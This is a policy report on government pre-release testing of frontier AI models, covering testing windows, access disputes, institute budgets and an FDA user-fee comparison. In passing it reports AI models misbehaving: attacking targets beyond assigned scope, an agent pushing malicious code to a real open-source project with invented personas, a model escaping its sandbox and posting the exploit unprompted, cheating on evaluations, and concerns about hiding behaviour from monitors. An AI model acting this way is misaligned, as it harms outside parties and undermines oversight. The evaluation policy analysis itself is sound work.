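GPT-6 Astra launched on 3 September, while AISI was rebuilding its security after a July incident and had paused its riskiest cyber tests. AISI did test a pre-release version in a simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model attacked software suppliers outside its assigned targets in 29.2% of attempts, compared with 6.3% for Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* covered the finding at launch. Irregular also tested the model, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* lists three suites, one of which asks the model to break into current commercial software and hardware with no planted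 flaw.

AISI published a harder test of Astra on 1 December, 89 days after the launch. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Astra took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed attempt, again with its safeguards off, while Sol failed every time.

The US institute, CAISI, has published tests of Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) dates CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro to 1 May and reports that the model was about eight months behind the US frontier. In July, CAISI and AISI jointly assessed the cyber skills of Kimi K3 and also placed it behind the leading US models. With public weights, evaluators need no permission, can take as long as they like and know which version they have. But their findings come too late to delay the model's release.

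| Model and tester | Known dates | What the tester had and ran | What remained open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, AISI | Staff use from 24 February 2026, announcement on 7 April | Pre-release version; hacking challenges and two networks | Results above 100 million tokens; defended networks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version, AISI | Results in May | Both networks again | Defended networks |
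| GPT-5.5, AISI | Results around 1 May | 95 hacking challenges and the networks | Defended networks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, METR | Results on 26 June | Final and "railfree" versions; software tasks | Reliable time horizon; most tests of conduct |
| Claude Mythos 5.1, AISI | Release on 1 September | No access at release | Everything |
| GPT-6 Astra, AISI | Release on 3 September; results on 28 September and 1 December | Classifiers off; simulated supply-chain attacks, then a hardened network | Riskiest cyber tests before launch |
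| DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI | Results on 1 May | Public weights | Any test before release |
| Kimi K3, CAISI and AISI | Results in July | Cyber tests | Any full assessment, since the institutes called theirs preliminary |

### A model that changes during testing

After publishing its first results on Mythos Preview, AISI received and tested a newer checkpoint, a version of the model saved later in development. The newer version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, up from none. AISI concludes that its estimate of what the best models can do may change when an existing model gets a new version, even without a new release.

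Ten attempts are too few to measure the size of the change. If the two versions were equally good at The Last Ones, chance would produce a gap of three or more successes about 37% of the time. The Cooling Tower result makes it more likely that the improvement is real. By the formula used for the biology trial, telling a 30% success rate from a 60% one would take about 43 attempts with each version. At Fable 5.2's prices, that would cost roughly $5,500 per version, which is cheap enough to repeat whenever the model changes.

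The developer's and outside evaluators' results in one system card can also come from different versions of a model. Anthropic ran the evaluations in its Mythos Preview card on the final version unless otherwise noted, but gave outside groups early or pre-release versions. The released model may be better or worse than the one they tested.

AISI's own scores also changed between reports. In April it reported that Mythos Preview succeeded on expert-level hacking challenges 73% of the time. GPT-5.5 led a later comparison with 71.4%, so AISI's estimate for Mythos Preview must have dropped below that, perhaps because the set of tasks had changed.

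A regulator can use an early version of the model to build a scaffold and find broken tasks. It should run the attempts that count on the version the developer will release, and it needs a written commitment that the developer won't change the model afterwards without telling the regulator.

### The shortest possible calendar

Attempts don't depend on each other, so a tester with enough capacity can start them all at once, and the batch takes as long as its slowest attempt. On AISI's hardened network, the median attempt took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. Half of all attempts take longer than the median, so a batch of ten would take at least a day with GPT-6.2 Astra and two or more with GPT-6 Astra. The longest attempt on the Erdős problems took 84 hours.

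The time a rerun takes also depends on the speed of the developer's servers. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt used 73.1 million tokens, or about 1,300 per second, most of them presumably text the model was rereading. At that speed, a 50-million-token attempt takes about 10.5 hours. If the developer allowed only 50 attempts at a time, a suite of 355 would take about three days instead of half a day. The Commission's power to specify a minimum throughput therefore saves time as well as inconvenience.

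The work done by people takes much longer. The table gives the estimated shortest schedule for a regulator that already has working test environments and staff with security clearance. Three of the rows use published durations, and the others are assumptions.

| Step | Working days | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Check the access, the model version and its safeguards | 1–2 | Assumption |
| Try a few attempts and repair the environments | 2–3 | Assumption |
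| Adapt the scaffold to the new model | 5–8 | METR's two to three engineer-weeks for two models |
| Run the full suite | 1–4 | Single attempts of 15 to 84 hours |
| Repeat the tests that broke | 1–4 | The same |
| Read transcripts and settle scores | 3–5 | Assumption |
| Write up, and let the developer check for trade secrets | 2–5 | Assumption |
| Total | 15–31 | |

Evaluators outside Anthropic could have had about three to six weeks at most with Mythos Preview. Expert red-teaming takes a week or two and can overlap with the other steps. More engineers would shorten the work on the scaffold but couldn't do much to reduce the repeat runs, because testers often find a fault only after reading the results. On the hardened network, AISI had intended the models to break into the outer systems before reaching the protected ones, but a wrongly configured router let them skip that step. To fix this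 before publishing, an institute would have had to run the whole batch again.

Cheating by models gives evaluators more to read. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR's three estimates for Sol differ by a factor of more than 20 depending on how it treats cheating attempts, so someone has to decide case by case which successes were real. Software can help find suspicious transcripts. AISI has also released optstop, a tool that stops testing a task once its estimate is precise enough. This saves compute but does little to shorten the steps that take longest.

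The calendar includes no time to apply for clearance or build a test from scratch. Volunteers on Inspect Evals take five weeks to rewrite one published test, which would use up most or all of the window. The regulator therefore has to get clearances and build tests between launches, before it knows what the next model will be able to do.

### Access depends on consent

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes AISI's voluntary access to models as under threat, and in September 2026 that access partly failed. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a letter in which AISI wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1 when it was released. AISI therefore had zero days with the model before launch.

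Politico and others reported the same month that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. On 12 October the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan warned against assuming that access to another country's technology is permanent. AISI was among the outside testers of Mythos 5.2 before its release in November, so at least Anthropic had restored its access.

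The US reviews are voluntary too. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) reports that on 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before deployment. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* describes a possible mandatory scheme alongside these agreements, though nobody had defined how the two would fit together.

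Developers' own safety policies don't guarantee outside evaluators time before launch. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as the company explains it in the Mythos Preview card, outside assessments are one source of evidence among several, and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination. If a new model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, Anthropic must publish a discussion of how that affects its risk assessment. In that explanation, the company doesn't promise that an outsider will repeat its tests or have a minimum number of days for testing.

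Confidentiality agreements limit what evaluators can do with the time they get. METR tested Sol under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account. METR says it changed no conclusions because of this review and considers checking for trade secrets reasonable. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

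In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to be embedded in AI companies in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and committed Anthropic to accepting them. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators could follow a model through training instead of starting from nothing a few weeks before launch. METR's work on Sol suggests another benefit. METR worries that future models may learn to hide bad behaviour from their developer's monitoring, and argues that ordinary pre-launch tests can't rule this out because the check requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

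Embedding evaluators with a developer would give a regulator less independence than a rerun. The evaluators would probably work on the developer's equipment, and a company that had invited them could ask them to leave. They would be most useful for checking what a regulator otherwise has to take on trust, such as whether the developer listed all its attempts and whether it released the same version it handed over.

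### When a test reaches the real world

The incident that interrupted AISI's work happened during a routine test in which seven models made 122 attempts on two simulated networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools as a human attacker would. In the worst case, an agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's security team noticed it only on 28 July, when general monitoring picked up unusual traffic. Containing it then took about an hour.

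OpenAI (2026) reports that the other incident happened because Irregular had misconfigured the test environment. The models had internet access, although Irregular believed they did not and had told them so. The fictional target of one exercise had the same name as a real website, and the model broke into the real one. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic discovered Claude's attacks on three organisations by reviewing more than 141,000 cyber test runs. Two of the organisations it managed to contact had not noticed the attacks.

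AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations, Irregular paused the affected tests, and Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its work. Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 all came out during the pause. A regulator legally required to test each model before launch would have been without its most important tests for two months, and would have had to either delay all three releases or let them through unchecked.

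Evaluators now need more than a sealed virtual machine to test securely. AISI has committed to granting internet access only when there is a reason for it, monitoring tests as they run so that it can stop them, and designing each test on the assumption that the model may go beyond its instructions. It also checks that the task has a solution, since some of the July agents received faulty instructions that made the intended route look impossible. The prompt listed the systems the agents could attack but did not specify what they could do on the open internet.

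Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI tightened its rules for work on Astra, with isolated test environments, restricted networks and tools, stronger protection of the model's weights, and broader monitoring. A regulator that asked for the weights, as the EU rules allow, would presumably have to protect them at least as well. Australia's government has published guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*.

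Evaluators also need good records. SC Media's commentary argues that they should be able to tell months later which configuration each test used, because they may discover a fault long after the contract has ended. Test results can be dangerous. While OpenAI was measuring Astra on 20 recent browser vulnerabilities, the model found two others that nobody had reported, and OpenAI had to start disclosing them to the software's maintainers. A public tester would need a disclosure procedure before its first test.

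Isolation makes evaluations less realistic. An agent without internet access can't look things up or fetch tools, so it may score lower than a real attacker using the same model would. The agent may also be able to detect that it is in a sealed environment. In an experiment on AISI's platform, an agent inside a sandbox worked out which organisation was running it and inferred the identity of one of the people involved. A model that can do this could reasonably suspect that it is being tested. A safe imitation of the internet would help with both problems, but someone has to build and update it.

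### A fixed window in law

A legal minimum, such as 30 working days with the final version, would stop developers from shortening the window when a competitor is about to launch. It would also apply equally to all developers and let the regulator book experts in advance. The period could begin only when the developer has delivered everything the regulator needs, including a version without safeguards and enough server capacity, so that a developer that cooperated slowly would delay its own launch.

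The main objection to thirty working days is the six-week delay. If time horizons double every 131 days, as METR estimated in January, the newest public model would have a horizon about 20% shorter than it would without the wait. Defenders would also get new tools later, which matters when the model is good at finding security flaws. But developers already spend weeks testing, so part of this time isn't extra. The regulator could work alongside them on early versions and need only the last week or two for the final one.

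Staged release shortens the delay further. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to vetted partners, and OpenAI put GPT-5.6 through a preview period before general availability. A regulator could let defenders use a model under similar limits while the regulator finishes testing, and require the full testing window only before general release. This is riskier than waiting, because the model can leak or misbehave while partners are using it, but it keeps the main benefit of early access.

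A testing window before launch would also miss some of the danger. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before it was announced. In a test, an earlier internal version was asked to escape its sandbox. It did, and then posted details of the exploit on public websites without being told to. The window also would not cover open-weight models from foreign developers unless the law applied to those developers.

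I would expect a rigid deadline to cause trouble for the regulator as well.

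## Budgets, staff and compute of government testing institutes

A fixed testing window would require a regulator to have staff ready whenever a model arrives, and launches come in clusters. Mythos 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 all came out in the first 22 days of September 2026. If each rerun takes 15 to 31 working days, a regulator would have had to test at least two of these models at once, and probably all three.

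Governments publish total budgets, and sometimes staff numbers, for the institutes that might rerun evaluations. These budgets also pay for research, grants and standards, so they don't show how much is spent on testing.

### AISI's £66 million

On an undated page about its organisation, the UK's AI Security Institute reports funding of £66m per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. That is less than £660,000 per technical employee, and the money presumably also pays for its policy, operations and strategy teams.

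AISI doesn't say how much of its budget goes to testing. Its staff test leading models before and after launch, but they also study how to make models behave as intended, how to supervise models that may not, and how society can adapt to AI. AISI also says it "mobilises" more than £15m in grants for outside researchers, which suggests that partners contribute some of the money. It doesn't say what period the grants cover. If AISI paid all £15m from a single year's budget, it would have £51m left for everything else.

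Some of the spending supports both research and testing. For example, McFadyen and colleagues' research measured how scores rise with the token budget, and AISI can use the results to set token limits in its next test.

### What Congress gives CAISI

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. By October 2026 CAISI had become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, but its budget documents use the old name.

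Congress set CAISI's funding for fiscal 2026, which ended on 30 September, in guidance attached to a spending act. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the guidance as giving NIST "no less than" $55m for AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10m is for CAISI. Congress therefore set a minimum for NIST's AI work as a whole but did not guarantee CAISI any of it. The $10m has to cover research and standards as well as testing.

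ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, also puts the center's budget at $10m a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's. At an assumed $1.30 to the pound, the UK institute's £66m is about $86m, so the ratio is roughly right.

NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* puts CAISI's existing budget at $11m. The extra million may be an allowance for rising costs, because NIST added $0.947m for these to its AI work before requesting any new funding. NIST requested another $16.053m, which would bring CAISI's budget to $27m. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) gives the same total. *NIST Budget Update* (2026), by NIST officials Gates and Szakal, gives $28m, apparently because it counts the $0.947m as part of CAISI's increase.

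| Budget | Amount | Year | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | £66m | Each UK financial year | Testing, safety research, policy and operations |
| All of NIST's AI work | $56m | US fiscal 2026, enacted | 93 posts, including CAISI's |
| CAISI | Up to $10m | US fiscal 2026, enacted | Research, standards and testing |
| CAISI | $27m | US fiscal 2027, requested | The same, with 34 more posts |

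NIST doesn't give CAISI's own headcount, only the 93 posts for all its AI work. CAISI's budget alone also understates the federal effort. CAISI chairs a taskforce on national security testing whose other members include the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health, and the energy, defence and homeland security departments (NIST, 2026). These agencies presumably pay the specialists they lend.

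### What the extra $16 million would buy

NIST had to itemise its request, which makes it a useful guide to what extra testing capacity costs a government.

| Item | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Pay and benefits for 34 new posts | $5.08m |
| Research and development contracts | $2.96m |
| Other outside services | $2.71m |
| Equipment, maintenance and supplies | $2.44m |
| Communications, utilities and miscellaneous charges | $1.92m |
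| Grants | $0.83m |
| Travel, transport and printing | $0.11m |

NIST expects the 34 posts to provide 25 person-years of work in the first year, since it can't fill them all on the first day. Pay and benefits come to about $203,000 per person-year, while the whole increase comes to $642,000. A government that budgeted only for testers' pay and benefits would therefore have less than a third of the money NIST thinks it needs.

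The budget has no separate line for computing and model access. If NIST spent everything budgeted for outside services, equipment and communications on them, the total would be about $7.1m, plus whatever its research contractors spent. Few staff are specifically assigned to testing. The posts include five evaluation scientists and two specialists in offensive cyber work, alongside research scientists, engineers, IT staff, managers and administrators.

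NIST measures the results by counting published reports. With the increase, it would publish eight reports on frontier models in fiscal 2027 instead of four, and twelve a year from 2029 instead of five. At $16m, the four extra reports in 2027 would cost $4m each. If the increase stayed at $16m a year, the seven extra reports a year from 2029 would cost $2.3m each. Both figures are probably too high, because CAISI would also spend the money on standards and unpublished tests. Computing is a small part of the cost. Running AISI's cyber suite at full budget costs about $20,000 in tokens, which is 0.5% of $4m.

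The number of reports CAISI publishes is a poor measure of how much testing it does. A short comparison of a Chinese model counts the same as a full rerun of an American developer's tests. A centre that kept testing but stopped publishing would have a count of zero, which is close to what happened in 2026. The AP reports that Congress began asking in August why CAISI had suddenly stopped releasing reports.

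### Still waiting for the money

Congress hadn't approved the increase by late November. CAISI's is the only increase in a proposal that would cut NIST from $1.85bn to $854m, though much of that cut comes from removing one-off projects that Congress had added. The House's draft bill would give NIST's laboratories $725m, slightly less than the administration requested and well below their $844m in 2026. Gates and Szakal don't list a separate amount for CAISI in that draft. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) was still preparing its own version on 12 November.

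Meanwhile, the government was running on stopgap funding. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* reports that the Energy Department was operating at 2026 funding levels until 11 December, and CAISI was presumably in the same position. This period covered the first ten weeks of the fiscal year, and NIST had planned to hire 34 people during that year.

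In April, 26 organisations, including the Institute for Progress, Carnegie Mellon University and the software company Workday, asked House appropriators to raise both the $55m and the $10m, without naming a sum, in a letter published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI (2026)). In June the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte that would write CAISI into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money through a separate spending act. OpenAI, whose models CAISI would be testing, has also asked policymakers to give CAISI more money.

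### Why public supercomputers don't help much

Besides its budget, AISI lists priority access to more than £1.5bn of computing in the UK's AI Research Resource, which provides public computing for AI research, and in the national programme to build an exascale supercomputer (one that performs a billion billion operations a second). The £1.5bn is the value of machines that AISI shares with other users, so AISI can't spend it on tokens.

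Most of the models a regulator would want to test can't run on those machines, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep the weights of their leading models private and run them on their own hardware or a cloud partner's. To test Claude, an institute needs an account with enough capacity on that hardware, since more chips of its own wouldn't speed up the model's responses. Someone also has to pay for the tokens.

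A public supercomputer would be more useful for openly released models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which an institute can download and run privately. It could also supply the graphics processors for tests in which a model trains other models. On MLE-bench, those processors account for about half the cost. But openly released models tend to be cheap to rent, so running them on a public machine saves relatively little. On the EarthVerse benchmark, Claude Fable 5 cost more than 70 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash.

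If a developer handed over a model's weights, as the EU's rules allow the Commission to request, the regulator would need enough suitable chips and a data centre secure enough for some of the most valuable files in the industry. The model might also run poorly on chips it wasn't optimised for. For most tests, using the developer's servers with logging switched off would be simpler.

### Who pays for the tokens

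Neither AISI nor CAISI has said clearly who pays for the tokens it uses. Under its agreements with frontier developers, CAISI gets privileged access to models before and after release, shares its results in confidence, and may break the usual terms of service to try jailbreaks. NIST doesn't mention payment when it describes these terms, nor does AISI when it describes its own access as privileged. The EU's access rules don't make clear who pays either.

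Developers probably waive at least some of the charges. OpenAI gave Kapoor and colleagues free credits for their leaderboard. FedScoop reports that industry partners have committed $2.5bn in computing, model access, tokens and other support to the Genesis Mission, the US Energy Department's programme to speed up science with AI.

At ordinary token budgets, testing eight models a year on AISI's cyber suite would cost about $160,000, or $20,000 per model. That is 1.6% of CAISI's $10m allocation, so it hardly matters who pays. At a billion or more tokens per attempt, the suite costs about $500,000 per model. Eight models would then cost $4m, which is 40% of CAISI's allocation but less than 5% of AISI's roughly $86m. CAISI would have to choose between tokens and staff unless the developers paid.

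A developer that gives an institute free tokens can also limit the test. It might cap the number of simultaneous attempts or refuse a second run after a fault in the first, and the institute couldn't easily tell whether the developer was short of servers or reluctant to let the testing continue. Paying the list price would give the institute a customer's rights, but the developer would then earn money from its own inspection. A law could avoid both problems by requiring developers to provide a fixed amount of compute for each test, enough to cover repeats.

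Permission to break the terms of service may matter more to an institute than its token budget. Before OpenAI verified Kassianik and colleagues' account, GPT-5.6 Sol refused most of their hacking challenges. An institute with an ordinary account would have got the same useless result, however large its budget.

### Pay, vacancies and departures

NIST budgets a salary of either $143,913 or $169,279 for 31 of the 34 new posts, and $77,771 for the other three, which are support staff. These are planning figures, and individual offers may differ. The $120 an hour that Ord used for a software engineer comes to about $250,000 over a full working year, 47% more than the higher NIST salary. The leading AI companies probably pay their evaluation researchers more than $250,000, and they can offer shares, which a government can't.

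AISI has managed to hire senior people from the industry, since money isn't the only attraction. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and its research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Such hires know how the developers test, which saves a lot of time when adapting a scaffold, but they now examine companies they used to work for. The EU requires the Commission to consider an expert's recent contracts with AI developers, and that rule would apply to many of the best candidates.

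CAISI has had more trouble recruiting and keeping staff. In March, NIST asked its outside advisers how it could recruit AI researchers faster. In April, the government hired a director for CAISI and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cites the news site The Information.

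By November the AP was reporting that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be true. But for outsiders who rely on the centre to confirm a developer's results, a larger budget wouldn't make up for unpublished findings.

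Even an agency that has the money may not spend it right away. In fiscal 2025, NIST had $51m for AI but committed only $38m. It planned to commit $70m in 2026, more than that year's $56m, presumably by using what was left over. It had 81 AI posts in 2025 but only 67 full-time equivalents working in them. The ratio was the same across NIST's laboratories, so AI hiring doesn't seem to have been unusually slow. Still, a budget of 34 posts doesn't necessarily mean there are 34 testers.

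NIST based its estimate of 25 person-years on new staff starting, on average, about three months into the year. That seems optimistic for anyone who first needs a security clearance, and clearances matter most for the chemical, biological and cyber tests. NIST could avoid the wait by borrowing cleared specialists from the taskforce's other agencies, if those agencies could spare them during a launch.

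### Governments without a frontier developer

Elsewhere, AI testing tends to belong to bodies that already had another job. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, and found that four in five of the organisations that govern AI have mandates older than general-purpose models. A testing team inside a larger ministry or standards agency may not have its own published budget, which makes international comparisons difficult. These governments are also building the capacity to observe models more often than they are imposing duties on the companies that build them. Only 22% of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues found are in binding law.

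The joint testing exercise gives a rough idea of how many people the smaller institutes can put on a project. Its report lists 70 contributors, or about eight for each of the nine participants, which include Japan, Canada, Singapore, South Korea and the European Commission. Some of the 70 may be outside experts, and the participants probably have other staff who weren't involved. But eight people would struggle to run cyber, biological and conduct tests on one model in 15 to 31 working days, and could not test three models at once.

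Dividing the work meant that no single institute in that exercise would have needed staff who could read all nine languages. But sharing a rerun before launch requires the developer to give several governments access at once, and in September 2026 even AISI was not given access to Mythos 5.1. Schwab and colleagues describe these states as governing models built by companies they can't "license or tax", which would also make it hard to fund the testing through fees.

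### What developers spend

The institutes' budgets can't be compared directly with the developers' own testing budgets, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish theirs. A system card may describe dozens of tests without giving a total for tokens, staff or outside contractors. The developers' overall spending on computing isn't a useful substitute, because most of it goes to training and serving customers.

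Anthropic's review of more than 141,000 cyber test runs, which found that its models had attacked real organisations, gives one rough indication of scale. At the $10 that AISI paid for an average attempt, that many runs would cost about $1.4m, or 14% of CAISI's annual allocation, for one company's tests in one field. The estimate could be far off in either direction. Many of the runs may have been short, and Anthropic doesn't have to pay its own list prices. The estimate also leaves out the cost of the engineers who wrote the tasks and read the transcripts, which was probably most of the total.

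A regulator could get much better figures by asking developers for their token logs, which they could provide at almost no extra cost.

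## Review paid for by the reviewed: FDA user fees and similar schemes

Legislatures fund AISI and CAISI. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell a new medicine, covers about three-quarters of the cost of its drug reviews with user fees paid by drug companies. A government could charge AI developers similar fees for rerunning their tests, although the drug fees pay for a different kind of check and come from a much larger industry.

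### How the drug fees work

Congress introduced the fees in the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, when the FDA had too few reviewers for its workload. BIO's *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Background*, an account by the biotechnology industry's lobby group, puts the median review time in the late 1980s at 29 months. Companies sold more than 70% of new medicines abroad first. The industry agreed to pay as long as the fees were reasonable, the FDA spent them only on improving reviews, and the agency committed to targets for review speed.

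Each version of the law lasts five years. Before it expires, FDA officials negotiate the next set of fees, targets and projects with the industry's lobby groups and write the result into a commitment letter. Congress then passes a law to renew the fees. The current version, the seventh, runs until 30 September 2027.

A company pays the FDA an application fee when it seeks approval for a drug, and an annual program fee for each approved product. FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* page lists the rates for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The application fee is $4,600,753 if the application needs clinical data on safety or effectiveness, and half that if it doesn't. The program fee is $416,857.

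The FDA doesn't work out these fees from the hours a review takes. It starts with the total that the law lets it collect and divides it among the companies it expects to pay. The steps for fiscal 2026, from FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), were:

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Base, carried over from the previous year | $1,434.4m |
| Inflation (5.03%) | +$72.2m |
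| Recruiting and keeping scientific staff | +$4.0m |
| Change in expected workload | $0 |
| New posts agreed in the 2022 renewal | +$4.9m |
| Topping up reserves | $0 |
| Other costs of projects agreed in 2022 | +$40.6m |
| Total | $1,556.0m |

By law, application fees supply 20% of the total and program fees supply 80%. Over the previous ten years, companies had paid for an average of 66.469 full applications a year, counting a half-fee application as half. The FDA divided the application share, $311.2 million, by that average to get an application fee of $4,682,003. It divided the other $1,244.8 million among about 2,815 products to get a program fee of $442,213.

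Several of the steps respond to changes in the FDA's costs. The inflation figure combines growth in the agency's pay with growth in Washington-area prices. For the workload step, the FDA forecasts how many applications, meetings and reports it will handle from companies, then estimates the staff it will need. In 2026 it decided that the fees it already expected would cover any extra staff. The reserve step raises fees if the FDA has less than ten weeks of operating money saved and lowers them if it has more than fourteen.

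For fiscal 2027, FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* estimated revenue of $1.634 billion but warned that growing reserves would probably force a reduction. The application fee then fell by 1.7% and the program fee by 5.7%, according to RAPS, an association for people who work in medical regulation. If the FDA again used a ten-year average of paying applications, now about 65, the new application fee implies total revenue of roughly $1.5 billion.

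In return, the FDA commits to a goal of acting on 90% of applications within ten months for a standard review or six months for a priority review. Priority review is for drugs that could significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. For most new drugs, the clock starts 60 days after the company applies, so the total wait is about twelve months for a standard review and eight for a priority review. The FDA can reject a drug or ask for more evidence and still meet its deadline.

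### What the $23 million pays for

Since application fees supply a fifth of the revenue, dividing one by 0.2 gives the total fee revenue for each full application:

$$\frac{\$4{,}600{,}753}{0.2} \approx \$23.0\text{ million}$$

The FDA's own estimate of the cost of a thorough review of one product is much lower than this. In fiscal 2024 it spent $290.4 million reviewing 76 applications for new drugs and biological products, or $3.8 million each, according to FDA's *Fee Rate for Using a Priority Review Voucher in Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). The agency doesn't track the cost of priority reviews separately, so it assumes that fitting ten months of work into six makes a review 1.67 times as expensive. That gives $2.8 million for a standard review and $4.7 million for a priority one. Published estimates of the multiplier range from 1.48 to 2.35.

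Those 76 reviews used about a sixth of the programme's $1.77 billion cost that year. Much of the rest pays for work before and after an application. In fiscal 2024, the FDA's two main review centres had nearly 12,000 active files on companies' experimental drugs, answered almost 5,000 meeting requests with a meeting or a written reply, and received about 3,300 requests to change how a drug is made. The fees also pay for inspections, policy, research, and monitoring of side effects once a drug is on sale, including $10 million in fiscal 2025 for Sentinel, a safety surveillance system. The FDA may not spend them on reviewing generic drugs or on checking advertisements for drugs already on sale.

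The $23 million also counts only the applications that companies pay for. Drugs for rare diseases are usually exempt from the application fee, and small businesses can get a waiver for their first application. In fiscal 2025, companies paid for the equivalent of 68 full applications and paid nothing for another 51, according to FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Divided across both groups, that year's $1.458 billion in fee revenue comes to about $12 million per application. The FDA report describes the fees as pooled money and "not a fee for service".

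The programme cost $1.76 billion in fiscal 2025 and paid for 5,153 staff-years of work. Fees covered 77% of this, and Congress provided the other $399 million. The cost per staff-year was about $341,000, including rent and shared services, which is a little over half the figure implied by NIST's request for CAISI. At this rate, the average new-drug review takes about eleven staff-years, compared with about one for an eight-person team testing an AI model for 31 working days.

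Even the $3.8 million doesn't buy what an AI regulator would need for a rerun. Drug companies run and pay for their own trials, and the FDA doesn't repeat them. Its reviewers check the submitted data, question the company and inspect facilities, which in AI testing terms is mostly reanalysis. The FDA probably comes closest to a rerun with some biological products, for which it develops laboratory tests and has to release each batch before sale.

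The FDA has a good reason for stopping there, since a large trial can take years and thousands of patients. AI tests are far easier to repeat. A rerun of AISI's cyber suite costs about $20,000 in tokens, so an AI regulator could do more checking than the FDA does with much less money. The $3.8 million is a useful guide to the expert labour needed to examine one company's evidence properly. The $23 million is a better guide to the cost of keeping a whole regulator running between applications.

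### What would carry over to AI

The biggest difference is the number of payers. If one of the 2,815 fee-paying drug products left the market, the FDA could make up the money by charging the others $157 more a year. Perhaps half a dozen companies build the most capable AI models in the US. If six of them shared the $27 million that NIST requested for CAISI, each would pay $4.5 million, about the FDA's fee for one drug application. If one dropped out, the other five would each pay 20% more.

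Because so few companies would pay the fees, one of them could also gain a lot of influence by threatening to move its launches elsewhere or by contesting its bill. A drug company that submits one or two applications a year has much less leverage. The law could reduce this risk by making the fee a condition of selling in the country, so that a developer that left would lose its customers there.

Because AI launches come in clusters, income from launch fees would be uneven. Even for drugs, the number of paying applications varies, from about 81 in fiscal 2019 to 45 in 2022. In fiscal 2024, application fees brought in 25% less than the FDA had planned, but program fees came in 6% above plan, so the total missed its target by only 0.12%. A regulator funded only by launch fees would have plenty of money in a month like September 2026 and very little in a quiet one, while paying the same salaries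 in both.

A fee per launch also gives developers a reason to avoid calling a new version a launch. For example, the newer, apparently stronger checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview had no new name. The FDA has rules for deciding when a changed drug needs a new application, and since 2018 it has charged nothing extra for reviewing most other changes. An AI law would need its own rule for what counts as a launch, perhaps based on how much a model's test scores had changed. It would be simpler to charge developers every year and let the regulator test whichever versions it chose.

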